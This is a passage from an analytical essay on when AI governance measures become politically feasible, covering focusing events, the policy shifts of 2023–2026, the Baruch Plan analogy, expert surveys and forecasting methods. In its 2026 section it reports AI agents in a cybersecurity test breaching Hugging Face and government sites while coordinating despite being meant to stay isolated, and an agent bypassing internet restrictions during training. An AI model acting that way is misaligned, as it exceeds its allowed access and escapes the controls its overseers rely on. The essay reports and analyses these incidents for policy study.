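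People also dispute what an event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after a disaster, interest groups often try either to expand the issue or to contain it. After a tanker accident, a shipping company can blame the captain while environmentalists blame tanker design, and the two explanations lead to different laws.

The government in office strongly influences which diagnosis prevails. Disasters create pressure to "do something" (Birkland 2009), but many responses would count. An administration that dislikes regulation can respond with an inquiry or a voluntary code, which may relieve the pressure while burdening the industry much less than a statute would. The encyclopedia entry *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also stresses that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

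### 2023: attention without a disaster

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022. The release fits Birkland's definition poorly, because the product was popular and hardly anyone could point to a victim. But politicians could use the chatbot themselves, and researchers and executives were warning them, partly through open letters, that its successors might be dangerous.

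Governments moved quickly by their own standards. In July 2023, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external security testing of their models before release. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

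The declaration was not binding. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the week before that his government would not rush to regulate, because it could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. To gain that understanding, Britain turned an existing task force into the AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The United States announced its own institute within its national standards agency. The summit also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*.

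Testing by government experts therefore gained most from the change in climate. In early 2023 no government had a team able to examine a frontier model, and by the end of the year leading companies had agreed in principle to let such teams examine theirs. Licensing became a respectable proposal, as the Senate hearing that May showed, but no leading AI country adopted it for frontier models in general. Leaving everything to the companies became harder to defend in public, though most of the new arrangements still depended on their consent.

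A year later, some of the people who had wanted more were disappointed by the results. Anton Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window looked "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". By his account, California's frontier AI bill had failed and left an organised opposition behind, and Biden's order was in peril. The EU had passed its AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk of its uses and adds duties for general-purpose models. But the EU had used up much goodwill, and the Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Leicht saw Britain as an exception because the new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

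He blames the timing for much of this. Advocates asked for rules about capabilities that did not yet exist, so companies would face the paperwork immediately, while the benefits were years away and might never be visible. To be heard at all, advocates had to describe the danger vividly. Some had described AI-assisted pathogens and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the time posed only limited biological risks. Alliances also had drawbacks. Safety advocates in Brussels cared mainly about the provisions on general-purpose models, but when the whole Act was in danger they had to defend all of it, alongside allies whom industry and the right already disliked.

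Leicht thinks advocates should have used the window to build and protect the institutes, which had met little resistance and could give credible advice when the next window opened. He concedes that this argument is much weaker if dangerous capabilities arrive in a sudden jump, without moderate accidents first as warnings. He also judges that the campaigns may have done little to improve the chances of comprehensive legislation by 2028, which is hard to check because we can't observe what would have happened without them. His preference for institutes over rules was tested within weeks.

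### 2025: from safety to opportunity and security

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day, which ended the reporting duty for large models. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had founded the first AI safety institutes, refused to sign for different reasons. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance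 and said too little about national security.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said national security had for too long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

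The renamed institutes kept much of their earlier work. The British staff went on testing frontier models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the American centre the job of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks, which is close to what its predecessor had been founded to do. Leicht was right that an institute survives a hostile change of government more easily than a rule does. But new officials chose what the institutes would study. Work on weapons and hacking kept its standing under a heading those officials liked, while work on bias and discrimination lost it, although nobody had shown that this work had become less feasible.

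That spring, congressional Republicans also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The House passed a budget bill in May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected, and seventeen Republican governors joined them. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

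That margin understates support for the measure, since even Cruz, who had wanted it, voted to remove it. Once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain from being on the losing side. A vote count before the collapse would have shown a close contest. The episode does show that the climate in Washington had at least two parts that could change separately. A Republican Congress and an administration hostile to federal AI rules could not get rid of state rules, because Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own powers. Trump pursued the same aim by executive order in December 2025.

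Europe moved in the same direction, but more slowly. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

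Officials said the delay was needed because the standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Companies and several governments had also been complaining that the Act would hurt European competitiveness. Both reasons were real, and they are hard to separate, because a government that badly wanted the rules on time might have put more effort into the standards or accepted a difficult start without them. The Omnibus also strengthened the Act in places, adding bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI-generated intimate images that apply from December 2026. Legislators could point to specific victims of these harms, and the industry had little interest in defending such material.

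### 2026: incidents, pauses and a voluntary accord

The events of summer 2026 came much closer to being a focusing event in Birkland's sense. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* adds that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and that reports of similar episodes at other laboratories followed.

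The breach does not meet one part of the definition, because policymakers learned about it gradually and the company at fault knew the most at every stage. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, and the detailed investigations appeared on 26 August. This was less of a shock than an oil slick on the evening news, and it gave the companies time to respond before anyone could legislate.

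They responded mainly by stopping some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models, after an agent had bypassed internet restrictions during training (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of a new model.

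A frontier developer can therefore stop for weeks without a treaty, and many people had doubted that competition would allow this. But each case involved one company pausing certain activities to fix specific faults, on its own terms, so these cases are weak evidence about whether several rivals could sustain a longer pause together.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and finally cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Neither man could bring about industry coordination or international cooperation alone. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg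 of Meta implied that each company could rely on its own judgement and that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. He pointed to Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

President Trump took Zuckerberg's side in stronger language. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and by the end of the month he was saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Axios and the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies nevertheless signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

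The accord is more specific than the White House commitments of July 2023 about who inside a company should be responsible, and it has a Republican president's name on it. Neither is legally binding. Two administrations with opposite views of regulation, one facing a popular chatbot and the other a serious security breach, both ended up with promises from the companies, most likely because a president can obtain promises within weeks but needs Congress for almost anything stronger. The incidents did improve the prospects for outside auditing a good deal. An administration that had come in promising to free AI companies from oversight was now asking them to hire auditors. The prospects for mandatory licensing had not changed since Trump's June order.

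### The midterm elections

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) describes two rival networks that spent heavily on the campaign. Public First, which Amodei helps to fund and which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and has the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's backing, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its win rate was higher, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats and had said almost nothing about AI. It's also unclear what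 the network's money bought, since Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Public opinion is easier to read. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe winners in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on it, but they also report strong national headwinds against Republicans, so nobody can say how many of these candidates won because of AI. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful ballot measures were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans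 to zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, has reasons to play the result down, but it has a point. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills, so the vote is weak evidence of support for licensing frontier models.

The elections most directly changed who can ask questions, because Democrats will run the committees. Senator Ed Markey has promised so many subpoenas that technology executives will "need to plant new forests" for the paper. Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the bill for a pause, wants the new House majority to make AI a top priority. Passing a law will be harder. Leading the Future's spokesman told reporters that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which is true of ordinary legislation under the Senate's rules. A bill that got those votes would still face Trump's veto.

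Either side can therefore delay legislation more easily than pass it, as NDTV Profit notes. The same rule makes it harder for Congress to block state laws, because a moratorium on them would normally need sixty Senate votes too.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the White House, they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to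 exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Support for keeping humans involved in military decisions has therefore survived a complete change of political climate in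 Washington, and has apparently grown.

None of it limits what either country may build. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left open. Still, a year earlier few people would have predicted an incident channel between Trump and Xi. It is hard to tell whether the channel is the start of something larger or the most that the climate allows.

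### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Atomic energy offers a comparison whose outcome is known. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and to negotiate international control before an arms race began. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

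In 1944, the idea of international control made its author look suspect. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and within a year international control was official American policy. The financier Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the policy on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls.

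Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how this happened. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had asked a group of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to draft a scheme. The consultants concluded that inspections alone would not work, and proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries kept peaceful reactors under licence. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe find no other serious proposal of the time as intrusive.

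They argue that a spectacularly disruptive technology can "expand the realm of politically feasible policies", especially when people already feel that ordinary politics has failed. At the end of the Second World War, which had killed tens of millions, scientists had prestige and had organised themselves, and governments were already founding new international bodies. Proposals for controlling the bomb also existed. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the US government's senior science advisers, had suggested international inspections in September 1944, well before the public knew about the bomb.

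Baruch then changed the plan. He left mining largely to private companies, demanded swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources, with the United States giving up its bombs only at the end. If the process broke down halfway, the Americans would know where Soviet uranium and facilities were and would still have their weapons. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days by proposing the reverse order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

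Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Inspections posed a more basic problem that no drafting could remove. Any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it what to bomb, so Moscow could tolerate only inspections that would have missed too much.

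American support was also weaker than it looked. President Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch spoke, and Baruch was at best weakly committed. Some officials backed negotiations because the public wanted them and because they could blame Moscow when the talks failed. So it is doubtful that the United States even tried seriously. Hiroshima greatly raised the chance that a government would propose international control, but did much less to raise the chance that an attempt would succeed.

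The shock changed policy as well as what people could say. In August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American atomic energy under a civilian commission after a hard fight with supporters of military control. Congress could do that without other countries' agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not begin work until 1957, with powers that Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes as much weaker than those Baruch had proposed. The post suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. This is only one example, though, and creating the agency took eleven years and a different Soviet leader.

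Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case and that AI differs in several ways. Private companies build AI, it already has great economic value, and governments have more difficulty seeing what their rivals are doing. The bomb had also destroyed two cities before the negotiations started, while the breach of Hugging Face destroyed nothing comparable. Official enthusiasm lasted less than a year even after Hiroshima, so it may well fade faster after the incidents of 2026.

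The trade-off over inspections also helps explain the pattern of American and Chinese agreements in late 2026. The two governments can report incidents, swap testing methods and promise to keep humans involved in military decisions without opening their data centres to each other. But a treaty that capped the training of frontier models would probably need inspectors, or equipment that did their job, at sites both countries regard as vital to their security.

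## What experts say is possible, and how accurate they have been

In the spring of 2024, the political climate was unusually favorable to AI regulation, at least in Europe. EU governments were about to give final approval to the AI Act, and the first safety institutes were a few months old. Even so, European specialists who strongly wanted a global agreement on AI had only modest hopes of getting one.

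### Wanted more than expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on which AI governance measures experts consider feasible. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered, and revise their answers until they converge. A Policy Delphi uses similar rounds to bring out disagreements. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions, and 29 of them answered at least one of two rounds between April and June 2024. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second. The researchers let new participants join in the second round and showed the panel only general findings from the first, so the study was more like two linked surveys than a long debate.

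In the first round, 21 or 22 people rated each of several statements twice, once from very unlikely (1) to very likely (5) and once from very undesirable (1) to very desirable (5).

| Statement | Mean probability | Mean desirability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global treaties or governance bodies for AI exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 | 1.47 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 | 1.32 |
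| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 | 0.65 |

Most of the panel (86%) rated treaties "desirable" or "very desirable", but only 28% rated them "likely" or "very likely". Slightly under half wanted restrictions, and 46% thought restrictions were unlikely or very unlikely.

Ojanen and colleagues call this the desirability-probability gap and conclude that the most desirable policies seemed among the least feasible, but their figures support a weaker claim. Across the six hopeful statements the panel rated, mean probability ranged only from 2.68 to 3.23, close to the midpoint, while desirability varied much more. The gap is widest for treaties mainly because the panel liked treaties so much, and the least probable item, restrictions on large models, was also the least popular of the six. With about 22 answers per item, each mean has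 a standard error of roughly 0.2, so another panel could easily have ranked the three probabilities differently. A difference of 1.47 is too large to be explained by sampling error, although it compares two scales that don't share a unit.

The panel expected less than it wanted partly because four in five members thought AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. One respondent noted that even the EU, one of the regions most open to regulation, had settled on very basic safeguards for the largest open-source models in its AI Act. Ojanen and colleagues also blame talk of an AI race, because it makes policies that might mean losing the race no longer seem like options.

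They describe the less probable policies as less feasible too, but their panel rated only how likely each one was. Someone who thinks governments will never negotiate seriously would call a treaty unlikely, and so would someone who thinks they will negotiate and fail. These two people would give the same answer even though they disagree about conditional feasibility, the chance of success given a serious attempt. The 2.91 is therefore a poor reason for a funder to stop paying people to draft treaties, since it doesn't show whether the panel expected serious negotiations to fail or never to happen. The 36% who chose "neutral" on the likelihood of treaties may also have meant either even odds or that they had no idea.

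One result suggests that doubts about feasibility may affect priorities. When the panel had to rank five aspects of AI governance by importance, citizen participation came narrowly last. Ojanen and colleagues suggest this could be because panelists doubted it was feasible. But the panelists may have just cared more about the other four.

### Feasible, if the law required it

Other surveys did not ask about politics. In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked more than a hundred people with knowledge of AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of dozens of intermediate goals. The answers show which goals that community wanted funded, but they don't measure feasibility, because a low rating could mean either that a goal was worthless or that it was valuable but unachievable.

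Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked about feasibility in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, but only technical feasibility. They surveyed 76 experts in the second half of 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act and before Trump returned to office. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, and could mark a measure as not technically feasible.

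At least 91% of the experts surveyed considered each measure technically feasible. For incident reporting and the sharing of security information, 98% did, and between 70% and 91% agreed that it would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. The same share, 98%, considered independent audits before release feasible, and 62% to 87% agreed that they would work. Even the strictest of the favoured measures, thresholds set by a third party that would immediately halt development or deployment, was considered feasible by 97% and effective by 51% to 78%.

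These feasibility figures are probably too high. An expert who left the box blank for lack of a view would count as judging the measure feasible. Uuk and colleagues had also looked for practices that some companies already followed, which are feasible almost by definition. And they asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised them. This is a reasonable way to isolate technical feasibility, but it leaves out most of the problems that opponents of these measures predict. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people would have known most about the practical difficulties.

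The survey is still useful against the claim that audits or incident reports can't be done. Someone who says this in 2026 without giving a technical reason is disagreeing with nearly everyone in a fairly broad group of specialists. The survey results don't conflict with the separate claim that no legislature will require these measures.

### Doubts about enforcement and doubts about merit

A year later, AI researchers interviewed about an idea similar to those halting thresholds were much less sure of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research and could therefore speed up their own improvement. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies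 and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The interviewees split over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them. Most interviewees took the danger seriously, so indifference can't explain the split. The sceptics raised several kinds of objection, and it matters which kind a sceptic holds.

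Some doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be a nightmare. Others pointed out that a violation would be hard to define, since even ordinary software that speeds up other programs could count as a machine improving a machine.

Another objection, from a forecasting researcher, is that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it. As a hypothetical example, a government could ban any model that scores above 80% on a test of research skill. Inspectors could check the score easily, but a harmless model might score above 80% and a dangerous one might score below it. This problem would remain even if every company wanted to comply.

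Still other researchers thought red lines would be a bad idea even if they worked perfectly. One argued that AI might cross a threshold chosen today without much happening, in which case the rule would have blocked progress for no benefit. Another worried that a line could be drawn too early, and get in the way of useful work, or too late to help.

A reliable way for outsiders to see what a data centre is computing would address the concern of the researcher who feared a verification nightmare, but not that of the researcher who thinks fixed thresholds are a mistake and who might oppose them more strongly once they became enforceable. Some researchers objected that enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. This objection is harder to classify, because it sounds like a claim that enforcement is impossible but may be a judgement that it is possible and would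 do too much harm. Reporting that all of these people called red lines "infeasible" makes a disagreement about values look like a finding about what can be done.

Many sceptics of red lines preferred transparency. Field and colleagues say in their summary that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but in their detailed results they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. The two findings are compatible, because a person can welcome reporting duties without ranking them above a ban, but the count of five is firmer evidence. The proposals included requiring companies to report how far they had automated their own research, and giving outsiders more information about models that companies use only internally. Reports have an enforcement problem too, because someone has to check them. They are attractive because a badly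 chosen threshold does less damage if it triggers a report than if it stops the work.

The interviews took place weeks after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, while transparency bills were advancing in California and New York. Some researchers may have preferred transparency partly because it seemed achievable, and the interviews don't show whether they did or simply preferred it on the merits. The reasons participants gave are more informative than the counts of how many held each position, because both the sampling and the coding were loose. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they recruited ten of the 25 participants through referrals and professional contacts. Field developed the categories alone, and the team used the language model Claude to sort people's positions for the charts.

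### A simulation of political incentives

Interviews and surveys depend on what people are willing to say. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to predict what will happen to AI policies, whom they will affect, and whether each group will gain or lose. Its dataset contains 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents. An appendix describes an earlier version of the system that estimated political feasibility directly from the incentives of the people involved.

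Each simulated stakeholder tries to maximise

U = α(Re-elect) + β(Party) + γ(Econ) + δ(NatSec) + ε(Safety)

The terms stand for a measure's effects on re-election, the party's success, the economy, national security and AI safety, and the Greek letters are the weights the stakeholder gives them. Le and colleagues assume that ε is usually not the largest weight. A language model simulates the stakeholders, who include politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and research laboratories. Each one reports a stance between −2 and +2 and how much AI currently matters to it. A simulated government then weighs the stakeholders by their electoral power and estimates the probability that the measure will be adopted.

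This example uses invented numbers to show how a shock works in this model. Suppose a senator gives a weight of 0.40 to re-election, 0.25 to her party, 0.20 to the economy, 0.10 to national security and 0.05 to safety. A licensing bill would do nothing for her re-election (0), annoy her party (−0.5), slow the economy a little (−0.5), help national security slightly (+0.2) and greatly improve safety (+1). Her utility is 0 − 0.125 − 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 = −0.155, so she opposes the bill. Then an AI system causes a disaster. Her voters demand action, which raises the re-election term to +1, and her party stops objecting, which raises the party term to 0. Her utility is now 0.40 + 0 − 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.37, so she supports the bill, even though the weight she gives safety and the bill's effect on safety haven't changed.

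Le and colleagues ran two measures through five states of the world, one of them following an attack on an electricity grid.

| State of the world | Licence for frontier training | Reporting of large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with AI a niche issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| After the grid attack | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High unemployment that people blame on AI | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shrinking economy, with AI a source of growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
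| Before an election | 0.18 | 0.62 |

The incident makes the licence ten times as likely and removes the lighter measure's advantage. In a shrinking economy, the lighter measure regains its advantage, because the licence hinders growth while reporting costs little. This is a plausible picture of how climate affects feasibility, and it fits the account of focusing events in the previous section.

The figures are worth very little as a forecast, and Le and colleagues themselves label them "not empirical predictions". They keep the earlier system in the appendix for completeness and do not claim its results again. The numbers also look suspicious because the ten cells contain only five different values. The model gave 0.82 again when Le and colleagues imagined a real bill, which had in fact been vetoed, coming up a week after a catastrophic AI attack. The model may just tend to produce 0.82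 for "very likely", so the order of the scenarios is more informative than the exact values.

The earlier system was tested on neutral descriptions of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025. It predicted 77% correctly, with 95% on the clear cases and 66% on the hard ones. But those decisions may have been in the language model's training data. To rule out memory, Le and colleagues invented eight measures in fictional jurisdictions, and the model got all eight right. They also reversed the decisive incentive in five real cases, and the prediction reversed each time. This is decent evidence that the model based its predictions on incentives, but it can't show that legislatures act on incentives in the same way. The designers decided the right answers for the fictional cases, and nobody knows what would have happened in the reversed ones.

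Le and colleagues compared the system's policy advice with the choices of a panel of simulated experts, also played by language models, and they say a study with human experts is still missing. They coded by hand how effective each measure would be once in force.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 offers a rough comparison. Afterwards the United States got a voluntary accord with outside auditors, but by late November it had neither a licensing requirement nor a general federal reporting duty. The breach caused no power cuts, so it doesn't refute the 0.82 probability of adoption after a grid attack. But the outcome suggests that a serious incident is not enough by itself, and that a single probability of adoption leaves out a lot about who can veto a bill.

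### Scoring the predictions

Most AI bills fail, which makes it easy to look accurate. Le and colleagues identified 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 had become law. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about more than 97% of them without being able to pick out a single success. (The count may understate what Congress does, since it often puts AI provisions into larger bills, such as the annual defence act.)

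A fairer score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on measures that passed and the success rate on those that failed. Always predicting failure scores 0.50, because it is right about none of the measures that passed and all of those that failed. In the main benchmark, a language model scored 0.80 when given the name and summary of a measure, and 0.89 with a dated list of the events leading up to it. The higher score is only slightly above the 0.86 achieved by a rule based only on a measure's jurisdiction. That rule did well because measures from some places in the collection mostly passed and those from others mostly failed.

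The summaries also revealed the outcome of most of the US bills. When Le and colleagues showed three models only the bills' titles, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than always predicting failure. Their main model may also have remembered some outcomes from training. Its training data supposedly ended in September 2021, yet the model correctly answered four of six questions about policy outcomes from 2023 or later.

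A clean test needs measures that passed or failed after the model was trained. Recent failures are hard to find because a bill that has failed in practice may stay formally alive for up to two years, until its legislature adjourns, whereas passage is known immediately. Le and colleagues found only three usable failures: a vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures. They have saved 68 predictions about pending measures and will score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

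Human experts have made even fewer predictions that can be checked so far. The European panel leaned towards thinking that governments would not severely restrict large models in the next few years, and by late 2026 none of the main AI powers had done so. Ojanen and colleagues fairly count this in the panel's favour, though predictions that nothing drastic will happen are usually right. The deadline for the statement about treaties is 2030. The questionnaire had no item about the biggest change in European AI policy since 2024, the EU's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act. Panel members did see that enforcement could be a problem. When asked what would keep the Act up to date, 84% rated resources for enforcement as important, more than for any other factor, and several complained that the Commission had enforced EU data protection law weakly.

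Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are a better source in principle, because their users put dated percentages on specific events. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast that a bill will pass scores 0.01 if it fails and 0.81 if it passes. But a few questions about famous bills reveal little about forecasters' accuracy. If one bill in forty passes, it would take several hundred resolved questions to tell reliably whether people who say 5% are too optimistic. It would take more if the bills were before the same legislature, because one election can decide the outcome of many at once.

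There are too few cases to say whether experts on AI policy have been too pessimistic, too optimistic or about right, so their track record is weak evidence for or against any measure.

### Proposals that leave no result

More data would not fully solve this, because forecasts can influence which measures advocates attempt. Suppose there are 100 possible measures, each with a 30% chance of becoming law if someone seriously tries to pass it. Experts correctly give 50 of them a 30% chance but wrongly give the other 50 only 5%. Advocates work on the first 50, and 15 become law, as the experts predicted. Nobody attempts the other 50, so none of them becomes law, and the record doesn't show that the experts underestimated their chances.

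These experts' forecasts would score impressively well, even though their estimate for half the measures was too low by a factor of six. They gave some measures a 30% chance, and 30% of those happened. They said the other 50 would not happen, and none did. The low estimate prevented about 15 laws from passing, and nobody knows that those laws could have passed.

Experts who were too optimistic would find out within a few years, because advocates would try the overrated measures and nearly all of them would fail. The same asymmetry affects Kingdon's policy specialists, and collecting more forecasts doesn't remove it. AI policy experts may not be too pessimistic, though, because the record would look much the same if the measures they dropped really were hopeless.

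The failures that do get recorded can mislead as well. Legislators often introduce a bill to make a point or start an argument, knowing that the majority will ignore it. If the Sanders–Casar bill dies with the current Congress, forecasters will count one more failure for a pause on AI development. But a Republican Congress was always very likely to ignore a bill from two left-wing members, so its failure would be little evidence of what would happen if the leaders of either party made a pause their priority.

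One partial remedy is to look for a measure that advocates dropped in one jurisdiction and pursued in another, though the second place may have tried it because the climate there was better. Another is to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as whether a licensing bill will become law by the end of 2028 if a Senate committee approves one by the end of 2027. Forecasters then estimate conditional feasibility directly, but their forecasts can't be scored if the condition isn't met, which will happen most often with the measures that people consider hopeless.

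Occasionally someone attempts something supposedly impossible, and does so for reasons unrelated to any expert's estimate. OpenAI did this when it paused some of its training in August 2026. Until then, the belief that competition would rule out such a pause had hardly been tested.

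## How employers, funders and access to officials affect what researchers propose

A measure must be drafted before anyone can attempt it, and the people who draft AI governance measures depend on employers for salaries, funders for grants and officials for meetings. Like Kingdon's specialists, they may drop an idea because they expect one of these groups to react badly.

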